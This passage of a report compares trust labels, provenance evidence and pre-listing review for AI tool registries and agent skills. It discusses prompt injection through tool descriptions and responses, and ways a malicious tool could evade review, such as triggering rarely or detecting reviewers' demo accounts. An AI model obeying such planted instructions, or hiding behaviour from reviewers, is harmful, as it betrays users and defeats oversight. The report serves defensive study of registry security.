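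The decay rule is also severe, since even a perfect skill with no dependencies falls out of L3, the top level, after 29 days without an update. A finished time-zone converter may need no changes for a year, but its developer would have to publish trivial releases to keep it at L3. The community signal is open to the kind of inflation that worries Saha and Hemanth. Fake downloads could add up to 0.2 to a score, which is most of the distance between two levels.

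### How many tiers to use

The main weakness of the four-level scale is that it adds together different kinds of evidence, so popularity can make up for a poor result in behavioural analysis. Two-tier systems can also hide differences. Claude's Community label covers both an established company's connector and a hobbyist's, and Skilldex would put both in its lower tier.

A few labels that each report one fact would probably work better. A listing could show separately who published the tool, who built the package, and what the latest scan found and when. One of Docker's two schemes covered the build, and the other covered the publisher. With separate labels, a company could require a signed package and a scan from the past month without deciding how many downloads should offset a missing signature. The official MCP Registry's format already lets subregistries publish such facts separately.

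The drawback is that users have more to read, and many want a simple answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both provide one through a single badged tier above the ordinary listing. That is reasonable as long as the badge shows that a tool passed a specific check and anyone who needs the details can see them.

The table compares the tiers in use and the two proposals. "None stated" means that the operator or proposal describes no such effect.

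| Registry and tier | What earns it | Who checks | Display | Discovery | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry: listed | Control of the name; public availability | Registry, for the name only | No tier label | Subregistries can copy the entry | None stated |
| GitHub MCP Registry: listed | Selection by staff | GitHub | Place in a short list | Appears in GitHub's registry | None by default |
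| Company registry under "Registry only" | The company's approval | The company | Varies | Staff see approved servers | Only listed servers may run, though users can bypass this |
| Claude: Verified | Usefulness, then a test of each tool | Anthropic | Checkmark | Listed; can be suggested in chat | Same tool access; label affects some extras |
| Claude: Community | Automatic policy scan | Anthropic | Label and reminder | Listed; can be suggested in chat | Same tool access; label affects some extras |
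| Claude: Custom | A user adds the address | Nobody at Anthropic | Custom label | Not listed | Same underlying technology |
| ChatGPT and Codex: listed | Minimum standard | OpenAI | Ordinary listing | Useful plugins can get better placement | Set separately for each app |
| ChatGPT: OpenAI Verified | Selection, then a quality review | OpenAI | Badge | None stated | None stated |
| Docker: known publisher | Recognised publisher; code review | Docker | Icon | None stated | Local servers run in containers |
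| Docker: community | Code review | Docker | Icon | None stated | Local servers run in containers |
| OpenAI skills: system | Core function in Codex | OpenAI | Separate folder | Installed automatically | None stated |
| OpenAI skills: curated | Ready for production | OpenAI | Separate folder | Installed by name | None stated |
| OpenAI skills: experimental | Prototype for feedback | OpenAI | Separate folder | Installed by folder or address | None stated |
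| ClawHub: clean, suspicious or malicious | Verdict on the skill | Scanners | Verdict | Varies with the verdict | Skills that run have the agent's full privileges |
| Skills.sh: audit result | Verdict on the skill | Outside auditor | Result, date and reasons | None stated | None stated |
| Skilldex: verified | Published by Anthropic | Skilldex maintainers | Badge | Search filter | Never blocks installation |
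| Skilldex: community | A GitHub account | Automatic format check | Badge | Search filter | Never blocks installation |
| Bhardwaj's proposal: L0 to L3 | Trust score | Software | Level | None stated | Companies can require a minimum level |

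## What does a provenance record prove?

A registry that labels tools by publisher or builder needs evidence that the labels are true. Provenance is evidence of who published a tool, which source code it came from and how its maker built it. Each kind of provenance supports only a narrow claim. For example, a signature can show that a time-zone converter came from a particular company, but that company may have put instructions to redirect email in the tool's description.

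| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace authentication | The publisher controlled an account or domain | Who the publisher really is |
| Marker in the package | Someone able to publish the package accepted the listing's name | What the package contains |
| Hash | The file matches the one that someone hashed | Whether that file was the right one |
| Signature | Someone with a certain key signed the file | Whether a thief used the key, and whether the file is safe |
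| Build attestation | A certain build system made the file from certain source code | Whether an attacker had altered the source or the build |
| List of components | Which components the list's maker recorded | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |

### Control of an account or domain

A name in the official MCP Registry has two parts. In `io.github.alice/weather-server`, the part before the slash is the namespace, and only someone who controls the GitHub account `alice` can publish under it. A company can use its web domain instead, written backwards, so the owner of example.com publishes under `com.example`. The Model Context Protocol project accepts four main kinds of proof:

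- The publisher logs in to GitHub, and the registry grants the namespace for that account.
- An automated job on GitHub, called a workflow, presents a short-lived token that identifies it. The developer doesn't have to store a password for the registry.
- The publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records and signs a timestamp with the private key. The registry looks up the public key and checks the signature.
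- The publisher does the same but puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the domain's website.

Members of a GitHub organisation must now be Owners to publish to the registry under the organisation's name, which prevents a junior employee from overwriting its servers. A stolen credential can still do a lot of damage, because an organisation's registry token can overwrite every server in its namespace. If the organisation stores its login credential as an ordinary repository secret, anyone who can write to that repository can run code that reads it. The strongest safeguard the Model Context Protocol project recommends is having a person approve each release.

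Namespace authentication doesn't prevent look-alike names. If a bank publishes as `io.github.northbank`, a stranger can register the GitHub account `north-bank` and pass the same check. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* warns that such imitation remains a problem despite the checks, but doesn't count the cases.

SafeDep, a software security company, also found many duplicate entries, which it attributes to automated systems that repeatedly publish the same version of a server. It counted about 64.7 million server entries for only 1,691 distinct packages. These totals are hard to believe because Kraishan's count of the whole registry in August 2026 was only about a thousandth as large. SafeDep's article is undated, but its sample record is from December 2025. SafeDep may have counted the same records many times, although its explanation for the duplicates is plausible.

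### Control of the package

An MCP Registry entry often points to a package stored elsewhere, such as on npm. Without another check, anyone could list someone else's package as their own. The registry therefore checks that the package contains the server's registry name, as described in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*. The name must appear in a field called `mcpName` for npm packages, in the README for PyPI and NuGet packages, and in a label for container images.

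Only someone who can publish the package can add this marker, so a match shows that the package's publisher accepted the listing's name. It doesn't show that the package is harmless, since an attacker can add a marker to a malicious package too.

The rules are weaker for MCP bundles, which are single files that developers host on GitHub or GitLab. The file's address must contain "mcp", and the entry must include the file's hash. Neither requirement ties the file to the namespace's owner.

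### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so an application can compare hashes to check that it received the expected file. The MCP Registry stores each bundle's hash without checking it and relies on applications to check it before installation. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it. But as Nesbitt (2026) argues in *Signing is for the bad days*, a hash can't show whether the bytes were "ever the right bytes".

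A hash is also useless if nobody checks it. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code that a compromised registry had added to legitimate packages. By default, fewer than half checked for tampering using lockfiles, which can record expected hashes. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

A digital signature ties a file to a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. What the signature proves depends on the signer's role. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Linux distributions with registries such as npm. Debian builds packages on its own machines from source code that vetted packagers upload, so its signature shows that Debian built the package. A registry that accepts finished packages can only sign what it received, so a release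 uploaded with a stolen credential gets the same signature as a genuine one.

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything with it. The Update Framework, a design for securing software downloads, reduces this risk by dividing the work between several keys. Packages are approved with keys kept offline, while the key that must stay online can be used only to confirm that the current list is up to date. An attacker who breaks into the server and steals the online key therefore can't add or replace a package. Pautsch and colleagues report that PyPI is adopting this system.

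Docker already signs the servers it builds, and the chip maker NVIDIA signs its own agent skills. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that the signature covers the skill's whole folder, including the written instructions, which matters because text alone can make a skill harmful. A strict check fails if someone adds a file after signing. NVIDIA recommends scanning and reviewing a skill before signing it, and warns that a signature "does not prove a skill is safe".

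### Attestations, trusted publishing and SLSA

An attestation is a signed statement about a tool, such as which source code and build system produced it. Most package attestations rely on Sigstore, a signing service that can confirm a workflow's identity. For an npm package built on GitHub, the process works like this:

1. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package.
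2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived token that identifies it.
3. Sigstore checks the workflow's identity and issues a certificate for it. The workflow then signs an attestation containing the repository, the exact version of the source code and its own name.
4. npm checks the workflow's identity and accepts the package.

Trusted publishing lets a workflow publish with short-lived tokens instead of a long-lived password that someone could steal. But anyone who takes over the workflow can still publish through it.

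Registries differ in what their attestations record. Since July 2025, npm has created build attestations by default for trusted publishing, but only for builds on GitHub or GitLab. PyPI's default attestation records which trusted publisher uploaded a file, not how the file was built. A label showing only that an attestation exists could therefore refer to either kind.

It is unclear how many listed AI tools carry attestations. The MCP Registry's package rules don't require them. The project's sample publishing workflow checks a Sigstore signature, but that signature covers the program that uploads the registry entry, so it provides no evidence about how the developer built the server.

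SLSA, or Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that grades builds by how well they resist tampering. Level 1 requires only a record of the build, which may be easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a record that users can authenticate. This stops an impostor from presenting a package as the product of another project's repository (SLSA, 2026). npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2.

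Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't interfere with another and code running in a build can't reach the signing keys. Users no longer have to trust each developer's build setup. However, developers on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and users must then trust whoever controls that workflow.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) has a different purpose, which is to list a package's components. When a common component has a known flaw, a registry operator can search these lists for every affected tool. For AI agents, Pautsch and colleagues propose lists that also trace the tools, models, datasets and outside services an agent depends on. Even a complete list wouldn't show that the components are safe or that the agent uses them properly.

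### From a server's name to a running file

SafeDep's own MCP server, for example, is listed in the registry as `io.github.safedep/vet-mcp`, version 1.12.16. The namespace shows that the publisher controlled the `safedep` account on GitHub, but a user has to find out separately whether that account belongs to the real company. The entry also links to a source code repository, but the publisher supplied the link, so it isn't evidence that the program came from that code.

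The entry then points to a container image, a file that holds a program and what it needs to run, at `ghcr.io/safedep/vet:v1.12.16`. The registry requires the image to have a label with the server's name, which ties the image to the listing. But the address ends in a tag, `v1.12.16`, which the image's owner may be able to move to a different image. The registry also accepts a digest, a hash of the image, but this entry doesn't include one, so an application that follows the entry will download whichever image has the tag at the time.

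The entry has no signature or build attestation either. To learn how SafeDep built the image, a user would have to look for an attestation elsewhere and compare its repository and workflow with the expected ones. Docker then downloads the image and starts the program. Even after completing every check, the user would know only where the program came from, not whether it handles data safely.

A provenance record proves much less about a remote server, because the registry has no package in which to look for a marker. The Model Context Protocol project warns that the registry doesn't check whether a publisher controls the server's address. A stranger could list a bank's server under their own namespace, so the address doesn't show that the bank endorsed the listing. A company can make the connection clearer by using its domain as the namespace, so that `com.example/weather` points to a server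 on example.com.

Even then, nobody outside the company can inspect the code that is running. Publishing the source wouldn't be enough, because users couldn't tell whether the server was running that version.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that tie an AI agent's access to hashes of its tools, so that any change to the tools requires new approval. For an open-source tool, the hash covers the source code. For a closed-source tool, it covers only public information: the name, the version and the specification of how to call it. The maker of a remote email server could start copying messages without changing any of these, and the hash would still match.

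### Skill Cards on ClawHub

A Skill Card is a summary of a skill for people deciding whether to use it. The template in NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* includes fields for the skill's owner, licence, purpose, intended region of use, known risks, output and version. The author fills in the card, so most of it is the author's own claims. NVIDIA recommends linking the card to evidence such as a scan report and the source repository.

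When someone publishes a new version of a skill on ClawHub, an AI model weighs the results from three scanners along with other information about the skill, and the system generates a card. OpenClaw says the card shows who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what the scan found. It also says ClawHub verifies all of this itself instead of relying on the publisher's description.

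However, that verification doesn't mean the same thing for every field. ClawHub can match a skill to the account that published it, but a statement about what the skill can do depends on assessments by scanners and an AI model. The evidence for a skill's origin is also stronger for some skills than for others. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, if ClawHub has traced the source itself, its verification result includes a link to the exact version of the code. If the publisher only supplied a link, ClawHub keeps it in the underlying record but doesn't present it as verified.

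OpenClaw's verification command retrieves ClawHub's stored decision, so users have to trust ClawHub's server. Users can check the files in NVIDIA's signed skills themselves, using NVIDIA's certificate. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation treated a missing signature as informational, and the newer edition doesn't mention signatures, so ClawHub doesn't seem to require outside developers to sign their skills. ClawHub does keep a permanent record of each version, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, so a card can be tied to a particular release.

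### Malicious software with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers released 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a software project that publishes on npm. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI. The attackers had taken control of TanStack's build process, so they didn't have to forge its provenance records.

The attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the project's privileges, which let them plant altered files in a cache of files that later builds reuse. When TanStack's real release workflow ran, it loaded the altered files. The attackers' code then took the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages and sign their attestations.

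The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a user who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Several reports described the packages as having Level 3 provenance, but the build service didn't meet that level's requirements. According to SLSA, a service that met them would have prevented the attack by stopping the attackers from altering a cache used by another build.

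Level 3 would probably not have stopped an attack on Red Hat three weeks later. The attack affected at least 32 packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced it to an employee's compromised GitHub account. The attackers used the account to add malicious code without review, then triggered workflows that published it with valid provenance. The build service had accurately recorded what it built, but the source was malicious. A rule requiring evidence of code review might have blocked these releases.

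Problems with trusted publishing continued into the autumn. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported on another compromised npm package with valid provenance. In October, Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, described a weakness in the system itself. Nesbitt explains that npm had tied publishing permissions to a repository's name instead of its permanent identifier. Someone who acquired an abandoned name could presumably have published in the original owner's place. npm now cancels such permissions if nobody validates them within 48 hours.

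These attacks targeted ordinary software packages, but an MCP server distributed through npm depends on the same publishing system.

### How provenance helps after an attack

Provenance records can help investigators even when malware has valid provenance. In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a project on PyPI. The first releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations. A later batch had none, because the attackers had uploaded it directly with a leaked credential. Nesbitt points out that this difference let investigators separate the two batches. It also showed that the project had two weaknesses to fix, since replacing the credential would not have repaired the workflow.

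Records like these can also make revocation more precise. If attestations show that every malicious release came from one workflow during one week, a registry can withdraw those releases and leave earlier ones available. With a verified namespace, the registry also knows which account to suspend and whom to contact, though the account's owner may not be the culprit and, in the Red Hat case, was a victim.

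Provenance can prevent some attacks if someone sets strict rules and enforces them. A system called in-toto lets a project specify each step of its build and who may perform it. In 2024, investigators discovered that the release files of xz, a compression program, contained a backdoor that was missing from the public source code. Nesbitt argues that an in-toto rule requiring the release files to match the source code would have caught the backdoor.

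Independent rebuilding is a similar check, in which another organisation builds the same source code on its own machines and compares the results. This works only if the build normally produces identical files. It could have exposed the TanStack attack, because a clean build wouldn't have used the altered cache. It would have missed the Red Hat attack if the rebuilder had used the same malicious source.

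SLSA suggests a simpler safeguard, an alert for any package published during a failed workflow run. This might have caught the TanStack attack within minutes, because the runs that released the malicious packages to npm had ended in failure.

Few organisations can check every attestation for all the software they use. A trusted verifier could check them on their behalf and publish one signed summary of the results. A subregistry could do this for MCP servers, though its users would then depend on how strict its checks were.

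## How is a tool reviewed before it is listed?

Provenance shows where a tool came from, but finding out what the tool does requires examining it. Suppose a developer makes a plugin for scheduling calls across time zones. The plugin contains a skill with written instructions, and it converts times through an MCP server on the developer's own machines. The developer submits the plugin to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the skill on its own to ClawHub.

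### Anthropic's plugin review

Anthropic first checks that the developer has permission to change the source code. According to Anthropic's *Submit a plugin*, the code must be in a GitHub repository, and the submission portal checks the developer's permissions through GitHub. A stranger therefore can't submit the developer's repository, but could copy public code into a new one.

The developer then runs a validation step that checks the plugin's files against the directory's rules. The result covers one commit, a saved state of the code with its own identifier, so any later change needs a new validation. The developer also states in the portal whether the plugin stores personal data, how long it keeps data, and whether it sends any to services other than its declared connectors.

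After the developer submits the plugin, Anthropic validates the newest commit again and runs a security scan, with three possible results:

- The version passes, and the developer can ask to publish it.
- Anthropic holds the version, and a reviewer has to read and clear it before it can go live.
- The version fails, and the portal lists the rules it broke. After a failed security scan, the developer may see a category such as "Sends data to an undisclosed destination".

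By default, a version that passes becomes public only when an Anthropic reviewer publishes it at the developer's request, though Anthropic can let later versions of a plugin go live automatically. Anthropic says that reviewers read the versions it holds, but doesn't say how closely they look at versions that passed every check, so the human step for those may be brief.

The developer can appeal each decision once. If Anthropic accepts an appeal against a refused version, it publishes that version unchanged. A new commit replaces the refused version and ends the appeal. If Anthropic has rejected the whole submission, which happens when a new plugin fails its security scan, the developer can no longer appeal after editing or resubmitting the plugin.

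The MCP server behind the plugin must be submitted separately as a connector, through a lighter process. Anthropic requires the developer to confirm that they have run every tool and to accept seven policy statements, including one on prompt injection. An automatic scan is then normally enough for a Community listing, and reviewers ask for a test account only when considering the connector for the Verified label. So someone at Anthropic would normally handle the scheduling plugin before publication, but the server that does the conversions might reach users without anyone there having called it.

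### OpenAI's scans and test cases

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that the developer must first verify an individual or business identity, and that the directory shows the name attached to it. The developer then uploads the plugin as a single file, and automated checks look for problems in its listing and skills. OpenAI warned in July 2026 that skill scans could take up to two hours. According to *Submit plugins*, an August edition of OpenAI's instructions, those scans look for sensitive information, unnecessary requests for access, and instructions that conflict with safe or expected behaviour.

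The MCP server goes through two further checks. In the first, OpenAI gives the developer a token to place at a fixed address on the server's domain or its parent domain. Only someone who controls the website can do this, so the token is evidence that the publisher is linked to the server. The official MCP Registry doesn't require this evidence. In the second check, OpenAI connects to the server and saves a snapshot of its tools for the review, including their names, descriptions, input specifications and annotations. Annotations are hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

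The developer must also supply exactly five positive and three negative test cases. A positive case gives a user's request, the tools the model should call and the expected result. In OpenAI's example of a plugin for searching notes, one request is "Find my notes about the launch", for which the model should call `search_notes` and return matching notes with links. A negative case is a request that the plugin should not fulfil, such as OpenAI's example of a request for the notes plugin to transfer $100. For the scheduling plugin, a positive case could be a request to convert 3 p.m. Lisbon time to Tokyo time, and a negative case could be a request to delete a meeting.

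Reviewers need to run the test cases, so a server that requires sign-in must come with a demo account that works without a text-message code or another second sign-in step. The developer also records a video of the plugin in use. Plugins that contain only skills need neither test cases nor a video.

OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes the review as "automated scans or manual reviews", so it is unclear whether a person examines every plugin. The common reasons it lists for rejection are mostly about quality and disclosure, such as a server that reviewers can't reach, a failed test case, personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and annotations that don't match what a tool does.

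The test cases are a good check on whether a plugin works, but a weak one on whether it is malicious, because the developer writes them. The developer also creates the demo account, so a dishonest developer could program the server to detect that account and hide malicious behaviour while it is signed in.

After a plugin is approved, the developer decides when to publish it. If it is rejected, the developer can fix and resubmit it, or appeal by replying to the rejection email. OpenAI gives no estimate of how long a review takes and does not accept requests to speed one up.

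### ClawHub's scanners and AI judge

ClawHub used to publish skills before scanning them with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, under the process that OpenClaw announced in February 2026. It automatically approved skills that the scan found benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub now keeps a new release out of search and blocks its installation until the exact files submitted have passed the security checks. ClawHub doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time. A broken scanner would therefore delay the scheduling skill, whereas under the old process users might have installed it before any scan had finished.

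The version of this process that OpenClaw announced in mid-2026 used three scanners. A static analyser looked for dangerous code patterns, VirusTotal for malware, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions. In a final step called ClawScan, an AI agent running on OpenAI's Codex weighed the three reports alongside the skill's provenance, metadata and moderation history, and produced the verdict. SkillSpector's findings could not block a skill by themselves.

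OpenClaw says it has a judge because the scanners often disagree. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) shows sample output for a deliberately malicious test skill made by the security company Trail of Bits. The skill claims to summarise a data file, but it also prints all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. In the sample, a scanner from Cisco rates the skill safe with no findings, while SkillSpector reports two problems and advises caution. A judge that can open the skill's files can check them directly.

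According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the judge mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents fit together. A skill that publishes blog posts needs access to an account, so ClawScan does not count that access as malicious if the skill discloses it. The same request from a time zone skill would be much harder to explain.

The set of scanners keeps changing. The September 2026 edition of *Security Audits* lists another, Tencent's A.I.G, and the current edition no longer lists VirusTotal. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so for now ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This is a minor inconvenience for honest developers, because they can usually supply the readable source instead.

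According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, a publisher whose skill ClawHub blocks as malicious can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. An earlier edition, *Security + Moderation*, said owners could also request a new scan if they thought the first was wrong. Owners of banned accounts can appeal through a separate form. Detailed scan results help honest developers find the problem quickly, but they also show attackers what to disguise.

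### Rules for text that a model will read

Ordinary software stores have rules about malware, privacy and misleading listings. Registries of AI tools need additional rules, because a tool's description influences the model that reads it. The table lists five of these. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy includes all five for connectors, and OpenAI's plugin guidelines include the same rule or a similar one for most of them.

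| Rule | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|
| A description must match what the tool does | The model calls a tool that does something the user didn't want |
| No hidden or encoded instructions | A model obeys text that a human reader would miss |
| No steering the model towards or away from other tools | One tool hijacks or blocks another |
| No behavioural instructions fetched from outside | The model receives text that no reviewer has seen |
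| Reading and writing in separate tools | Permission to look something up also allows changes |

The rule on accurate descriptions matters most, because a reviewer can't judge whether a tool's access is reasonable without knowing its purpose. Anthropic wants each description to be narrow and to state when the model should call the tool. It also rejects descriptions that tell Claude to behave in ways unrelated to the tool's function. A time-zone converter that redirected email would break both the rule on accurate descriptions and the one on steering.

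Developers may also steer models toward their tools for commercial reasons. OpenAI bans tool names such as `pick_me`, `best` and `official`, and descriptions that disparage competitors. Without such a rule, honest developers would feel pressure to exaggerate too. ClawHub similarly protects its own labels by rejecting topic tags such as "verified", "trusted" and "official" from publishers.

The ban on fetching instructions from outside protects the review, because a skill that told the model to download instructions from a website could pass every check and then change its behaviour. Anthropic's beta feature for delivering skills through MCP servers seems to weaken this protection, since those skills change whenever the server does. Under OpenAI's August instructions, which were more cautious, OpenAI copied a server's skills at submission and did not update them live.

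The rule on separate tools exists because of how applications ask for permission. In Claude, a tool marked read-only can run without a permission prompt each time, while a tool marked destructive always triggers one. A tool that could both fetch and delete calendar events would fit neither mark, so Anthropic rejects it even if its description explains which operations are safe. OpenAI has a related rule against general-purpose tools that can run operations the server hasn't listed individually for review.

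Both companies also exclude some tools altogether. Neither accepts tools that transfer money, though Anthropic can make exceptions in writing. This limits the damage a faulty review can cause, but it also keeps out legitimate payment tools.

### What reviewers can and can't check

Reading is enough to find many violations. A person or a scanner can compare a description with the inputs a tool requests, notice encoded text, or read through a script bundled with a skill. One audit report, ClawHub's *CC Plugin* (2026), found a script that deletes old cached files. The skill disclosed this, but the report warned that running the script without checking could remove the wrong files. The report stated that ClawScan "does not execute the skill", so the finding came from reading alone.

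Other faults appear only when someone runs the tool. A reviewer has to call the converter to learn whether it gives the right time in Tokyo, whether its error messages are useful, and whether its responses contain personal data that nobody asked for. A reviewer can test a read-only mark by calling the tool and then checking the demo account for changes.

Running a tool shows its behaviour only for the inputs the reviewer tried. Suppose a malicious converter adds harmful instructions to one response in a thousand, chosen at random. Eight test calls would have less than a 1% chance of catching it. If the converter added the instructions only on a particular date or for a particular customer, the tests would probably never catch it.

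Reviewers can't check some things before listing a tool, such as the code on a remote server or what the server's owner does with data. The developer of a scheduling plugin might tell Anthropic that its server deletes everything after 30 days, and Anthropic would have to take this on trust. A review before listing also can't cover changes made later.

Reviewers cannot test every combination of tools, because a directory of 1,000 tools contains 499,500 pairs and one user may connect a dozen tools at once. The rules against mentioning or steering other tools are a practical substitute, since a reviewer can enforce them by reading each description separately. These rules do not protect against a server that puts such instructions in its responses.

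### Lessons from Alexa skills and ChatGPT plugins

The three operators' submission guides describe their review steps but give no figures for how many harmful tools those steps catch. The best experimental evidence on review comes from older stores for voice assistants, which had a similar problem. An Alexa skill is an add-on for Amazon's voice assistant, and it usually runs on servers that Amazon can't inspect. *"Are you home alone?" "Yes"* (2020) describes Amazon's certification tests, which covered function, voice interface, policy and security. Developers whose skills failed could revise and resubmit them.

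Cheng and colleagues tested this process in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). Over 15 months they submitted 234 Alexa skills that deliberately broke Amazon's content or privacy policies, and Amazon certified all of them. Google did better on the same kind of test but still approved 148 of 381. *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021) reports that Amazon certified the skills because its vetting was largely manual and included little testing of their spoken responses. The survey recommends automated testing, access to the code on developers' servers, and a new review whenever that code changes.

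In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021), Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. They showed that a developer could publish under any company's name and, after approval, change a skill's server code to ask users for private information. About 23% of the skills that requested access to sensitive data had privacy policies that didn't fully disclose it. However, they found no substantial real-world abuse of look-alike skill names, so attackers don't always exploit a weak check.

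Mistakes were not always fixed after outsiders reported them. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) describes a skill called "Praise Me", which asked users for personal data aloud, bypassing Amazon's consent system. Its privacy policy link led to a pornographic website. Both problems remained more than two years after researchers reported the skill.

Certification did seem to catch simpler faults. *SkillScanner* (2023) examined the code of 93 skills that were also in Amazon's store. In 14 of them, the code had no privacy policy or used an invalid phrase for starting the skill, but the published versions did not have these problems. Amazon had probably rejected the skills until their developers corrected them, though the study could not confirm this. Both faults are easy to spot on a form. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, reviewers had to notice what a skill would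 say or ask in conversation, which takes more effort.

ChatGPT's first plugin store opened in 2023. In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner worked out how plugins, users and the ChatGPT platform could attack one another, then looked for listed plugins whose design made such attacks possible. Some plugins asked users to type in login details for their own servers. A dishonest developer could have collected those details in the same way, though Iqbal and colleagues did not accuse these developers of malice.

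Current review processes have fixed several of these weaknesses. OpenAI now bans plugins that collect passwords or other credentials, and it verifies publishers' names, which should make it much harder to pose as a well-known company. All three operators scan first submissions automatically, so they depend less on one reviewer's attention. Anthropic and ClawHub receive a skill's complete files, whereas Amazon certified many skills without seeing the code that ran them.

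Remote MCP servers have the same weakness as Alexa skills, because their code stays with the developer, who can change it after review. OpenAI checks published servers again every day, but it acknowledges that a change takes effect before any scan can detect it. Running an experiment like Cheng and colleagues' on today's directories, with the operators' consent, would show how much the new scans and rules have improved on Amazon's record.

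## How well do automated scanners detect malicious tools?

Registries rely heavily on automated scanners, but these often disagree about the same tool. The largest public comparison is *ClawHub Security Signals*, a dataset that Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA built on 31 May 2026. It covers the latest versions of 67,453 skills and gives the results of three scanners for each, along with the final verdict of ClawScan, ClawHub's AI judge, which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in almost every case.

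The table shows how many skills each scanner rated suspicious or malicious.

| Scanner | What it mainly inspects | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities | 32,856 | 48.71% |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| ClawHub's static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 | 6.57% |

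At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, had flags from all three scanners. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner.

### How much the scanners overlap

Overlap between two scanners can be measured by dividing the number of skills both flagged by the number at least one flagged. VirusTotal and SkillSpector flagged 3,286 of the same skills. Adding their separate totals and subtracting this shared count gives 34,795 skills flagged by at least one, so their overlap is 9.4%. The overlap for the other two pairs of scanners is 10.4% and 6.5%.

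Some overlap would occur by chance. SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of all skills, so if VirusTotal had flagged its 5,225 skills at random, about 2,545 of them would also have been flagged by SkillSpector. The actual overlap was only 29% higher. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. No pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

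The 9.4% overlap slightly overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills as VirusTotal. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been only 15.9%. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills.

### Why the scanners disagree

VirusTotal looks for known malware, while NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* lists privilege escalation, tool misuse and tool poisoning among SkillSpector's targets.

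One skill in the dataset copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login already stored on the computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the judge rated it clean because the skill openly describes what it does. Koc and colleagues argue that both results are correct, since a SkillSpector warning describes the access a user is accepting rather than any wrongdoing by the developer.

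The judge's verdicts seem to show the scanners specialising. This table gives the share of skills under each verdict that each scanner flagged.

| Verdict | Skills | SkillSpector | VirusTotal | Static analysis | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 32.7% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 75.3% | 12.7% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 6.8% | 72.8% | 12.6% | 24.3% |

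SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills and few of the malicious ones, while VirusTotal did the opposite. Koc and colleagues say this is because the scanners check different places, since malware is usually in bundled code while excessive access shows up in the instructions.

The 6.8% figure is weak evidence for that explanation, though the explanation is plausible. SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, and it flagged the other 14. Its results were missing for fewer than 2% of skills overall, so the 6.8% figure probably reflects how ClawHub processed malicious skills more than what SkillSpector can detect.

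### Why the verdicts are not ground truth

Grading the scanners against the judge's verdicts could make them look more accurate than they are, because the judge was given their results before deciding. If VirusTotal wrongly reported malware and the judge accepted the report, the error would count as a correct detection. SkillSpector also uses an AI model for part of its analysis, so it and the judge could make the same mistakes.

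A malicious verdict doesn't always mean malware. The judge gave one to a browser automation skill that promotes ways around websites' bot checks, though the skill may not harm the person who installs it. An antivirus engine that doesn't flag this skill hasn't made a detection error.

Koc and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the verdicts a "silver standard". People have checked some of the malicious skills, but the first release doesn't include the labels they assigned. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose not to use ClawHub's verdicts as evidence that a skill was malicious in *MaliciousSkillBench*, a collection of 9,740 labelled skills from 13 public sources.

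### Tests against human judgement

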